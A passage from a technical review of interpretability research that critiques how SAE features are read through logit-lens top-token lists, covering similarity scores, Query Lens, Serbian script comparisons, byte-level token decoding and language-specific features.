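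They also measured the effect of removing features. For up to 100 passing features per layer, they took the text that activates the feature most and cut it off at the token where the activation peaks. Then they set the feature to zero and recorded how much the logit of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed a feature that fails all three criteria, fires at the same position and has a decoder vector of nearly the same length. Across 16 layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison features. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

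These numbers overstate the contrast. Both changes are measured on the passing feature's top token, which the other feature has no particular reason to affect. The text is also the passing feature's best example, and Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activities that multiply them. The choice of text and the unmatched activities also affect their comparison of the whole output distribution, where removing a passing feature again had a much larger effect. Since they report the change in logit without its sign, a feature that lowers its top token's logit would count as a success too. The ablations show that removing a passing feature has a sizeable effect on the token at the top of its list, but not that features with incoherent lists have less effect.

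### What edit distance rewards

Feature 16382, from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, passes with the top tokens "␣Ex", "␣ex", "ex", "␣EX", "Ex", "EX", "␣exh", "␣EXC", "␣eks" and "exc". Liu and Deng give its edit similarity as 0.3296. Recomputing the score from these ten tokens gives the same number if capital and lowercase letters count as different and the leading space counts as a character. By this measure, "ex" has a similarity of 0 to "EX" and 0.67 to "exc".

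The same calculation can be applied to other lists, including those from the invented vocabularies.

| Top tokens | Edit similarity |
|---|---|
| ␣wide, wide, ␣Wide | 0.73 |
| ␣wide, ␣broad, ␣vast | 0.18 |
| ␣dog, ␣chien, ␣perro, ␣Hund, 犬 | 0.10 |
| oad, de, ␣vast | 0.07 |

Three spellings of one word get the top score. This confound makes a feature look narrower than it is, yet here it raises the feature's score. "Wide", "broad" and "vast" are more informative but fall below the cutoff for Gemma 2 9B. They would pass in the other two models, but hardly because of their meaning. Any two five-letter words with no letters in common score 0.17 if both begin with a space, which is already above the cutoffs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama. The words for "dog" in five languages score only 0.10, although the judge is explicitly instructed to count translations of one word as coherent.

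A list such as that of feature 16382 usually gets a short label. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, illustrates the standard procedure with a feature whose top tokens include "Food" and "food", which researchers interpret as a "food" concept. The equivalent for feature 16382 would be an "ex" concept, but it is unclear what that would mean. The feature might promote the prefix meaning "former", as in "ex-president", the noun in "my ex", or the opening letters of words such as "exhaust" and "except", where "ex" no longer has a clear meaning of its own in English.

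The lower half of the list is the most informative. "␣exh" and "exc" are fragments that begin ordinary words, which counts against "former". "␣eks" is how Danish and Indonesian, among other languages, spell the start of words like "eksport", so the feature may promote a sound or a Latin prefix across spellings. Liu and Deng's judge would have missed these clues because it was given only the top five tokens, which for this feature are "␣Ex", "␣ex", "ex", "␣EX" and "Ex". Under its instructions, the judge should accept one word in several capitalizations. It should also reject tokens that only share a few letters, a rule that might apply to the full list.

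The ablation wouldn't distinguish the three readings either, since it measures the logit of "␣Ex", which should change under all of them. To tell them apart, one would have to amplify the feature and see how the model continues after "ex". Whole words can also be ambiguous. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of "bug", where the insect and the software error share one row of the unembedding matrix.

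Feature 7099 in the same layer is much easier to interpret. Its list has several spellings of "your", then "yours", the Thai "ของคุณ" and the Lithuanian "jūsų" (both "your"), and the Korean "당신" ("you"). The Thai and English tokens share no letters, so spelling can't explain why the feature promotes both. Nothing in the "Ex" list rules out a spelling-based reading so clearly. The translations lower the edit similarity, because the Thai token scores zero against every other token. The feature still passes, at 0.3581, because enough of the remaining tokens are variants of "your".

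### Neighbours in embedding space

Cosine similarity may not correct for this, because although it compares learned vectors and ignores letters, the vectors themselves may group tokens by spelling. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) examined the input embeddings of six models with between 135 million and 671 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, close relatives of the models in Liu and Deng's study. After subtracting the average embedding from all vectors, he found the five tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each of 20 words and counted how many were the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation.

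In DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the six, all five neighbours of "run" were typographic variants of it, and "running", "runner" and "ran" did not appear. About two thirds of the neighbours were typographic variants across the two word groups that gave clean measurements, which were "run" with its relatives and words ending in "-tion". The other two groups contained words that some tokenizers split, which distorts the comparison.

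Twenty words is a small sample, and a list of five is short. A common word may have four or five typographic variants in a vocabulary, and these could fill the list, so "running" would count as absent even if it came sixth. Shravan also trained a small GPT-2 model and compared each word's ten nearest neighbours with hand-made lists of word families. At the embedding layer, 28% of the neighbours were true relatives, but this fell to 16% after two transformer layers. The embeddings therefore reflect word families to some extent, but a word's typographic variants are closer to it than its relatives are.

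So the cosine criterion is a less independent check than it appears. A list such as "run", "Run", "␣RUN" is likely to score well on both similarity measures, and better than "run", "ran", "runner". Neither measure distinguishes a feature for a word from a feature for its spelling, and a feature for a morpheme that occurs in many different words is unlikely to score well on either.

### Features the rule would miss

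The entropy criterion excludes some features that do well on the similarity criteria. If two tokens tie for first place, the entropy is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is above the cutoff in both Gemma models. A Gemma feature that promoted "wide" and "␣wide" equally would fail, even though its list would be about as clear as possible. Feature 7099 has an entropy of 0.0006, so its top token has over 99.99% of the probability. Llama's cutoff is much higher, corresponding to about 18 equally likely tokens.

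Features for large classes of tokens are unlikely to count as meaningful under this rule. Among Bloom and Lin's examples, the GPT-2 features for tokens without a leading space, for words in capitals and for "-ing" verbs all spread their effect over many tokens. A similar feature in Gemma would fail the entropy test if its logits were at all even. This could exclude a feature like the "-ing" one, which of the three most plausibly represents a morpheme. The rule also ignores the bottom of the ranking, so it misses features whose main effect is to suppress tokens.

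A feature can also fail when the tokenizer splits the words it promotes. The list "oad", "de", "␣vast" belongs to a feature that promotes words for large extent, but it scores close to zero on edit similarity. The rule does miss some meaningful lists, since in Gemma 2 9B the judge found a coherent meaning in about 14% of the lists that had failed all three criteria.

Other features may fail because their effects don't show up in any direct list of tokens. Liu and Deng found that many features strongly influence the next layer's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions. Removing one of these features changed the attention pattern far more than removing a comparable feature. In the Gemma models, features that failed the rule tended to be more involved in attention than features that passed. A list computed directly from the unembedding matrix leaves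 out these effects, so a feature with an incoherent list may still have a definite function.

### A rival explanation: the missing layers

*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) attributes unreadable lists mainly to the layers that the logit lens leaves out. The slides for the paper describe the logit lens's lists for early features as diffuse and full of subword pieces. They give the same explanation for this, although the description could easily pass for that of a tokenizer problem. The paper's method, also called Query Lens, puts the missing layers back.

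The derivation starts with a small change in the activity $z_i$ of a feature at layer $\ell$ with decoder direction $d_i$. Let $h_L$ be the residual stream after the last layer $L$. Leaving out the rescaling, the logits are $W_U h_L$. Raising $z_i$ by one unit adds $d_i$ to the residual stream $h_\ell$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{logits}}{\partial z_i} = W_U\,\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\,d_i$$

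The middle factor contains everything the later layers do. Each layer has two blocks, attention ($A$) and a feed-forward network ($M$), and each block adds its output to the stream:

$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + A(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + M(h_{\text{mid}})$$

If $J_A$ and $J_M$ are the Jacobians of the two blocks, the derivatives of these steps are $I + J_A$ and $I + J_M$. The identity matrix $I$ is there because the stream also carries the old vector forward unchanged. Multiplying the steps for all later layers gives

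$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = \prod_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)$$

where the factors for later layers stand further to the left. With only two blocks left, the product expands to

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,d_i = d_i + J_1 d_i + J_2 d_i + J_2 J_1 d_i$$

The first term, multiplied by $W_U$, is the logit lens reading. The next two are each block's response to the feature itself, and the last is the second block's response to the first block's response. With four layers left, there are eight blocks and 256 such terms. Lee and colleagues get the same sum in one pass, without computing each term separately, by starting with $u = d_i$ and replacing $u$ with $u + Ju$ at each block.

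The invented model shows how a later block can change the list of top tokens. Suppose a feature has the direction $d = (-1, 1)$. In vocabulary 1, its direct effect is 1 for "␣wife" and "␣brown", 0 for "␣wide" and "␣vast", and −1 for "␣broad", so the top two tokens have unrelated meanings. Now suppose one block remains and its Jacobian turns $d$ into $(3, 0)$. The total is $(-1, 1) + (3, 0) = (2, 1)$, the direction from the original example, and the list becomes "␣wide", "␣broad", "␣vast", which are all words for large extent.

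Query Lens also finds which input tokens activate a feature. It traces the feature's encoder direction back through the earlier layers to the input embeddings. A token can only change by being replaced with another, so the method ranks each possible replacement by how well the difference between its embedding and the current token's matches the direction that would raise the feature's activity.

Lee and colleagues compute the Jacobians on about 33,000 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The Jacobians depend on the text, so the method depends on a corpus, as the Jacobian lens does. *Sparse Readout Prism* points out that the corpus can affect which tokens a lens predicts. The effect seems small here. For GPT-2 small, the output lists from three separate samples shared 89% of their combined tokens on average.

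### How much Query Lens improves the lists

Lee and colleagues give each list of 25 tokens an input score and an output score. For the input score, they collect passages that activate the feature, take the most strongly activating token from each, and calculate the share of these tokens that are in the list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after 100 neutral openings, find the 25 next tokens that rise most in the model's ranking, and calculate the share of those that are in the list. Arad and colleagues use the name "output score" for a different measure.

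| Model | Input score, logit lens | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, logit lens | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens improves the input scores greatly but improves the output scores, which matter more for reading what a feature promotes, only modestly. On output in GPT-2 small, the logit lens finds about three of the 25 tokens and Query Lens finds nearly four. In the two largest models, the gain is less than half a token and the confidence intervals overlap. The tuned lens does no better than the logit lens on output, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its training on whole residual-stream vectors, where many features are active at once.

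Output scores depend strongly on depth, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the scores for 100 features at each of four layers of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. The middle column includes only the direct effect and the separate responses of single blocks, not later blocks' responses to those responses.

| Layer | Logit lens | Single responses only | Full Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
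| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

At layer 7 the later layers account for most of what can be predicted, although all the scores are low. At layer 22 the plain logit lens is best. Lee and colleagues attribute this to variance in the Jacobians, which change from one text to another. Each added term brings more of this variation, and close to the output the later layers contribute too little to offset it.

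Llama's near-zero pass rate in the early layers fits this explanation, but it also fits Liu and Deng's view that those features recognize input tokens and promote nothing in particular. Running Query Lens on the same features and applying the three criteria to the new lists could help tell the two explanations apart. Neither paper does this. Lee and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and had GPT-5 nano rate the lists instead of applying the three criteria.

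### Which fragments disappear and which remain

A feature from the first layer of GPT-2 small shows how Query Lens can improve a token list. The logit lens list mixes "␣biologist" and "␣ecology" with tokens such as "␣resil", "soDeliveryDate", "ried", "stru" and "gie", and is rated 3 out of 10. The Query Lens list includes "␣forestry", "␣deforestation", "␣forests", "␣WWF" and "␣zoo", and is rated 9. The public summary of *Query Lens* mentions a more striking case, a feature that had decoded to random symbols and turned out to be about food. In the paper, the food feature is an input-side example, so it concerns what activates the feature, not what it promotes.

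"Ried" and "gie", which are not pieces of "forestry", are in the first list because their rows happen to align with a vector that the later layers have yet to process. A vocabulary with many fragments will produce many such accidental matches. The tokenizer determines only what these matches look like, since with a vocabulary of whole words they would be unrelated words instead.

Query Lens can't reassemble the words a feature promotes when the tokenizer splits them, because, like the other lenses, it ranks only single tokens. In the invented model, adding the missing block gives the direction $(2, 1)$. Vocabulary 2 turns this into "oad", "de", "␣vast" and "␣wi", as before, so "broad" still appears only as a fragment. The repaired forest list still contains "forestation", which can end "reforestation" or "afforestation" and is readable only because so much of the word is left. The "Ex" list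 has the same limit, since every use of "␣ex" shares one row.

The evaluation can't measure this remaining problem. The output score compares one set of single tokens with another, so a list of fragments gets the top score if steering promotes the same fragments. The instructions for GPT-5 nano's ratings tell it to consider the whole word behind a piece, such as "Kansas" for "ansas". But one worked example in those instructions is a list about managers that includes "Sup", "ervis" and "or" alongside "supervisor", and the sample answer counts such fragments as unrelated to the theme. If GPT-5 nano follows that example, it would give a feature a lower rating for promoting "supervisor" in three pieces.

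## Serbian in two scripts, and characters cut into bytes

In English, a different spelling usually means a different word, so it is hard to separate the effect of tokens from the effect of meaning. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because its speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed table converts one into the other. "Reka" and "река" are the same word, meaning "river", but a tokenizer gives them different tokens. The two versions of a sentence should activate the same features in a model if those features depend on meaning, and different features if they depend on tokens.

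### The same sentence in both alphabets

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested this with 30 short sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for comparison. Google Translate turned the English originals into Cyrillic Serbian, and a conversion table produced the Latin version. Karne ran the texts through five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of active features, $F$ and $F'$:

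$$J = \frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}$$

The overlap score is 1 if the two sets of features are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Averaged over models and layers, the same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58, while unrelated sentences in the two scripts scored 0.28. A sentence and its paraphrase in the same script scored about 0.54, so Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the features less than changing the words. That holds only for the larger models. In the smallest model, the score was 0.50 across scripts and about 0.6 for paraphrases. In the largest, it was 0.65 across scripts and 0.50 for paraphrases.

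In a second, larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, and the overlaps in the table are averages over all 62 layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
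| English sentence and its English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a text activates about 22 features. For sets of that size, an overlap of 0.73 means the two texts share about 19 features, 0.39 means about 12, and 0.13 means 5. The ordering was similar in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

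Other changes of script have a larger effect. Karne cites Verma and colleagues, who found that a language with a non-Latin script activates largely different features when written in Latin letters. Karne's explanation is that such romanized text is rare in training data, whereas Serbs write in both alphabets.

### How far the labels carry over

In the second study, Karne also tests whether a feature's automatic label holds in another language or script. Karne selected features that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose Neuronpedia label describes a topic rather than a surface form. If the label is right, such a feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it doesn't. The next table shows the miss rates beside the number of tokens per word, which Karne reports separately.

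| Text | Tokens per word | Misses, layer 16 | Misses, layer 53 | Misses, average of four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 1.23 | 14.8% | 7.3% | 10.1% |
| Russian original | 1.88 | 16.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% |
| Serbian, Latin | 1.98 | 20.8% | 25.6% | 22.2% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 2.26 | 21.3% | 34.6% | 26.1% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian in Latin script, but not in Serbian in Cyrillic. Another, labelled "diseases and conditions", fires on a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic but not on the same sentence in Latin script. At layer 53, features fail to fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence 1.35 times as often as on the Latin version, although the two differ only in alphabet.

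Comparing Serbian with English and Russian is less fair than comparing the two scripts. Karne chose the features because they fire on English and Russian, which lowers the miss rates for those languages, so Karne treats the measured gap to Serbian as an upper bound. The results stayed the same when Karne skipped the step that selects topic labels, so the miss rates reflect how reliably the features fire and would be about the same whatever the features were labeled. When a feature misses, the model may still represent the content, since a more general feature may fire instead.

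Karne attributes the pattern to training data. English dominates web text, Russian makes up 6 to 7% of pages and Serbian about 0.2%, and by one estimate 70% of Serbian online is in Latin script. The first study had assumed that the two scripts are about equally common. But the miss rates also rise in the same order as the tokens per word. Models see less of rare forms of writing in training, and BPE cuts them more finely, so four kinds of text can't separate the two explanations. The effect of depth counts against the simplest tokenizer explanation, because the two scripts have almost the same miss rate at layer 16 even though Cyrillic is cut more finely from the start.

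### What Karne correlated

Both studies test whether tokenization explains their results. For each Serbian sentence, Karne subtracted the Latin version's token count from the Cyrillic version's and correlated the difference with the feature overlap between the two versions. The correlation was $r = 0.055$ in the first study, which is indistinguishable from zero, and $r = -0.172$ in the second, where the Cyrillic version had 5.4 more tokens on average. In the second study, the difference in token count therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in overlap ($r^2 \approx 0.03$). Karne concludes that tokenization doesn't drive the results.

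The test supports a narrower conclusion than this, because a correlation can detect only effects that vary from one sentence to the next. Every sentence in the study has different tokens in the two scripts. If that difference alone removed a fifth of each pair's shared features, the average overlap would fall but the correlation would stay at zero.

The number of tokens is also a poor guide to where the cuts fall. "Rekama", a plural form of "reka", consists of the stem "rek-" and the ending "-ama". Suppose a tokenizer splits the Latin version into rek|ama and the Cyrillic one into ре|кама. Both versions have two tokens, but the Cyrillic split cuts through the stem instead of separating it from the ending.

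Karne reads the features at the last token, which in an ordinary written sentence is a full stop, the same token in both scripts. The shared full stop can't explain the whole overlap, because unrelated sentences also end in full stops and overlap much less. But reading at the last token probably leaves out most features that are active only in the middle of a split word, where one would expect the tokenizer to matter most.

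The first study also has a statistical weakness. Its reported p-value of 0.188 is consistent with about 570 data points, but it used only 30 sentence triplets, so the same sentences must appear many times, presumably once for each model and layer.

Even a perfect version of this test would reveal little about top-token lists, because whether a feature fires depends on its encoder direction, while its list comes from its decoder direction. Suppose a vocabulary has a token for "␣reka" but splits "река" into ␣ре|ка, and a feature for rivers fires equally strongly on both words. The overlap between the scripts is then perfect, but the feature's single list can show the Latin word whole and the Cyrillic word only in pieces.

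Neither study looked at the tokens the features promote or changed a feature to see what the model would write. Karne names the lack of causal tests as a limitation of the first study. The main models are also unsuitable for studying cuts inside a letter, because Gemma's byte-fallback tokenizer splits Serbian words only between letters. The byte-level tokenizers of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen can also split inside a letter.

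### Decoding a Hebrew list

Neuronpedia lists these top tokens for feature 29719 in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B: "×", "ש", "×ij", "×", "ת", "immel", "×ŀ", "×ķ×", "×Ļ×" and "×Ķ". Two of them are Hebrew letters. Most of the rest look like multiplication signs, some with stray letters from Latvian or Dutch.

The odd symbols come from a convention in GPT-2's code. BPE on bytes needs a printable symbol for each of the 256 possible bytes because the BPE program fails on spaces and control characters, according to a comment in the code reproduced in the documentation of the chip company Cerebras. Bytes 33–126, 161–172 and 174–255 keep the symbol with the same number in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, according to the documentation of splintr, a tokenizer library. The other 68 bytes take the symbols from number 256 onwards, in order. This is also why many tools print a space as "Ġ".

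With this rule, one can decode "×ŀ" by hand:

1. The symbol "×" has the Unicode number 215. This is in the range that keeps its own symbol, so the byte is 215, or D7 in hexadecimal.
2. The symbol "ŀ" has the number 320, which is 64 places after 256. Bytes 0 to 32 take up the first 33 places, so 31 are left to count from the next displaced byte, 127. The result is 158, or 9E.
3. In binary, D7 9E is 11010111 10011110. UTF-8 marks the first byte of a two-byte character with 110 and the second with 10. Removing these markers leaves 10111 011110, which is 1502, the Unicode number of the Hebrew letter מ (mem).

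The token is therefore a complete letter, and only the display is at fault. The same procedure gives the rest of the list.

| Shown as | Bytes | Content of the token |
|---|---|---|
| × | D7 | First half of a Hebrew letter |
| ש | D7 A9 | The letter shin |
| ×ij | D7 91 | The letter ב (bet) |
| × | D7, probably after a space | First half of a Hebrew letter |
| ת | D7 AA | The letter tav |
| immel | five ASCII letters | A fragment in Latin script |
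| ×ŀ | D7 9E | The letter מ (mem) |
| ×ķ× | D7 95 D7 | The letter ו (vav) and half of another |
| ×Ļ× | D7 99 D7 | The letter י (yod) and half of another |
| ×Ķ | D7 94 | The letter ה (he) |

Three of the seven scrambled entries are whole letters that a better web page would display correctly, and the other four are fragments. No web page could display "×ķ×" as readable text, because the token ends halfway through a letter. BPE produced this token because vav (D7 95) is common and every Hebrew letter starts with the byte D7, so D7 95 D7 occurs more often than vav followed by any particular letter.

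The decoded list is easy to interpret because nine of its ten tokens are Hebrew. Even the lone byte D7 is informative, because in valid text it can only begin a character from the Hebrew block. It is more useful than the fragment B6 8C, which belongs to no single script. The feature's automatic label, "non-English characters or symbols in the text", is much vaguer.

The Hebrew letters ש, ב, מ and ה in the decoded list are also prefixes meaning "that", "in", "from" and "the". The feature may promote these prefixes or simply any Hebrew text, and, as with the "Ex" list, we can't tell which from the tokens alone.

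How tokens are displayed can also affect automatic scores. Liu and Deng's edit similarity is 0 for מ and ה because they are different letters. The same two tokens score 0.5 when they are written as "×ŀ" and "×Ķ", because they then share one symbol out of two. Anyone who applies such a measure to a byte-level vocabulary has to decode the tokens first.

### Chinese characters, and lists that stay unclear

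The positive list for feature 9172 in layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, also on Neuronpedia, is "ning", "èī¯", "é£İäºij", "Composer", "emachine", "bang", "å¯Ŀ", "âĵ", "Bang" and "ç¨Ĺ". The display fault accounts for four of the five scrambled entries, which should read 良 ("good"), 风云 (literally "wind and cloud"), 寝 ("sleep") and 稗 (a kind of millet). The other, "âĵ", holds only two of the three bytes of a circled letter such as ⓐ.

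Unlike the Hebrew list, this one remains puzzling even when decoded, because the words have no obvious connection. They also give little support to the label, "Japanese suffixes and names", since 风 is a simplified Chinese form that Japanese doesn't use. The labeller also saw text that activates the feature, so the label may describe that text instead.

The token with the lowest logit is 舌头 ("tongue"), which appears as "èĪĮ头" because the page has repaired only the second character. On both pages, a character appears correctly only if all its bytes keep their own symbols, which is why ש is readable in the Hebrew list and ב is not.

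Some features do promote pieces of characters. On Neuronpedia, the top tokens for one GPT-2 feature are "¼", "ĥ", "ĸ", "¾", "Ĵ", "¿", "¸", "»", "¹" and "ĺ". These decode to the bytes BC, 83, 96, BE, 92, BF, B8, BB, B9 and 98. All ten lie between 80 and BF, the range UTF-8 reserves for the second and later bytes of a character. The feature activates on passages containing Greek, Russian and Korean, including "íķľêµŃ", which is 한국 ("Korea"). It probably helps the model complete a character after the first byte or two. If so, a list of fragments describes the feature correctly, as it did for the base64 features in the one-layer model. Neuronpedia has a second GPT-2 feature with a very similar list.

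The labels for such features often describe how the tokens are displayed instead of the text they encode. The first of these GPT-2 features is labelled "accented characters from different languages", which fits the stand-in symbols better than it fits Korean. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5's label for another feature is 'phrases containing the characters "âĢĵ"'. Those symbols stand for the bytes E2 80 93, which encode an en dash. A further feature has two labels on Neuronpedia, "Non-English text" and one that describes a detector of decoding errors and the replacement character "�". Software prints that character when it receives bytes that don't form valid text, so the labeller may have mistaken a fault in its own input for the feature's subject.

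### Features for a language and for its word endings

Lists full of one script suggest that some features are specific to a language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues searched for such features in Llama 3.2 1B (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 2025), using SAEs on the output of each layer's feed-forward network. They counted a feature as language-specific if it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in one language, and no more than half as often in any other. Of the two million features, 540 met these conditions for one of 15 languages.

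GPT-4.1 then described each feature from the 40 passages that activated it most. Its descriptions of early-layer features mostly mentioned suffixes, affixes and word stems, and for Bulgarian also single Cyrillic letters. Its descriptions of later-layer features more often mentioned phrases and sentence structure. In another test, a model used the descriptions to predict where the features fire and was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

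The tokenizer, rather than any discovery of morphemes by the model, may explain why these features look like suffix features. When the tokenizer splits most words of a language into a stem-like piece and a short remainder, a feature that fires on remainders will look like a suffix feature, or like a letter feature if the tokenizer splits words into letters. The selection rule also makes it unlikely that any of the 540 features stands for one particular suffix, since few suffixes make up a tenth of all tokens. Andrylie and colleagues note that the tokenizer covers some languages incompletely, especially Korean, Japanese and Chinese.

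One Turkish feature in layer 10 fires even more strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. Turkish has a present tense in "-ar", "-er" or "-ir", and Spanish infinitives happen to end in the same letters. The feature may respond to a shared token, a shared position at the end of a verb, or something more abstract. Testing the feature on Turkish endings that have no Spanish lookalike could help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't do this.

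These descriptions concern what activates the features. To find what the features promote, Andrylie and colleagues looked at their direct effects. Features in shallow layers tended to promote generic tokens or a mixture of languages, and only those in deeper layers promoted words and word forms of their own language. An early-layer feature can therefore have a label about Spanish suffixes even though few of its top promoted tokens are Spanish.

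Suppressing all the features for one language together made the model worse at predicting that language and had relatively little effect on its predictions in other languages. Amplifying them often made the model switch to that language, though strong amplification also produced more incoherent text.

### Active on Portuguese, but not promoting it

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) reports that many features that fire consistently on text in a given language don't raise the logits of that language's tokens. One example, from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, is active on 88% of all tokens. Another fires on headings and punctuation. A researcher who fed the model only Portuguese might mistake both for Portuguese features.

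To fix this, they also run the model on random tokens. For each sentence in the language, they draw a random sequence of about the same length from the vocabulary. They discard any feature that fires on all the random sequences, since it can't depend on the language. With 100 sentences in each language, this removes almost every candidate and leaves fewer than five features per language. Random sequences contain many word fragments from different scripts, so the filter should also remove features that respond to fragments in general.

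The few features that remain influence what the model writes. Wong and colleagues removed the two strongest at each layer and measured how well the model predicted text in five languages. Predictions got worse only for the language whose features they removed, and mostly in the later layers. But removing English features had almost no effect, perhaps because the model spreads English over many features.

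For steering, they gave the model an English sentence to translate without naming the target language, and added the features for one of twelve languages. The model had to write in that language and translate well. Averaged over three models, this method had a combined score of 21.8, compared with 20.5 for the best alternative steering method and 30.8 for naming the language in the prompt. Without the random-token filter, Llama wrote in the right language only about one-eighteenth as often. So most features that fire reliably on a language are of little use for producing it.

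Wong and colleagues don't report how many of the discarded features had misleading lists, and they base their remark about logits on inspecting individual pages. The steering result is stronger evidence because it depends on text the model generated, not on a list of tokens. It also shows why the Serbian overlaps can't establish what features promote. Some of the features both scripts activate may be of this general kind, responding to the end of a sentence or to punctuation.

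### Romanized fragments in late layers

If the two scripts share most of their features, something else must determine which alphabet the model writes in. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Latin Substrate* by having a model convert words from one script to another. In their main example, Llama 2 13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Before the Devanagari letters appear, the logit lens shows the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40, which together approximate the word's pronunciation, "kaduva".

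To measure how common this is, Gurgurov and colleagues counted the steps at which a romanized piece of the target word was the lens's top token with a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared in the last ten layers of all five models they tested and for every target script. They suggest that Latin script is a shared intermediate form for converting between scripts.

They treat the lens readings as "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence", because the final unembedding wasn't trained to decode intermediate layers. One can read a romanized form out of the activations, but the model may not be using it.

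The vocabulary is another reason for caution, because "ka" is a short, common Latin string with its own token, whereas the Devanagari letter क takes three bytes. In a model whose tokenizer splits such letters, an activation that represents only the sound could appear as "ka" because no single token represents क. Gurgurov and colleagues chose Llama 2 for their illustration because its tokenizer keeps Devanagari characters whole, while Llama 3's splits them into bytes and makes the lens output hard to read. Romanized pieces come first in Llama 2 as well, which suggests that missing tokens aren't the whole explanation. Whether the top tokens reveal the language a model computes in is a separate question.

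Their causal experiments don't depend on reading top tokens. They looked for attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention block, whose activity affects the choice of script. For each head, they swapped in its activity from the same sentence in the other script and measured the change in this margin:

$$m = \log\sum_{t\in V_{\text{native}}} e^{\ell_t} - \log\sum_{t\in V_{\text{Latin}}} e^{\ell_t}$$

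Here $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the two sets contain the tokens that begin with a native-script or a Latin character. The margin uses the same logits as a top-token list but adds them up over a whole script, so it doesn't matter whether a few spelling variants fill the first ten places. It is unclear which set should include a token with only two of a letter's three bytes.

Five attention heads in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B affected which script it answered in. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the model prompts in romanized Hindi and replaced these heads' activity at every step with activity from the Devanagari version. The model answered in Devanagari on all 70 prompts. Replacing the activity only for the first token worked 36% of the time, and replacing that of five random heads never worked. The opposite switch, from Devanagari to Latin, succeeded in 77% of cases.

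This late choice of script fits Karne's finding that the overlap between Latin and Cyrillic Serbian stays high for most of the network and drops sharply near the output. It also complicates the reading of a middle-layer feature, which may promote the word for "river" in whichever script the text is using, with later heads determining the script. The feature's direct effect excludes those heads, so a list containing only "␣reka" would not show that the feature favours Latin script.

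## One hidden state, two lenses: English and Chinese readings

Researchers who apply the logit lens to the middle layers of a multilingual model often find English words, even when the prompt and the answer are both in other languages. Some have concluded that such models work in English and translate at the end. They treat the language of the top token as evidence about the language of the computation, but the top token could be English because the vocabulary contains more whole words for English than for most other languages, or because of the lens itself.

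### "Flower" on the way from "fleur" to 花

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was almost 90% English. One of its prompts lists four French words with Chinese translations and ends with "fleur", leaving the model to supply the Chinese word. The final layer correctly ranks 花 first, but in earlier layers the logit lens's top token is "flower". In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither language stands out in the first 40. English then dominates until layer 70, and Chinese dominates in the last ten.

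Measuring this requires matching tokens to words. For Chinese, Wendler and colleagues chose words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. Llama 2's tokenizer splits many of the German, French and Russian words, so they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a word. For "flower" these include "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. They dropped words that begin with the same token in English and the target language, such as "photograph" and "photographier". The sum still overstates the word's probability, because "fl" begins many other words, including the French "fleur". For 花, the sum also includes the byte E8, which begins 4,095 other characters.

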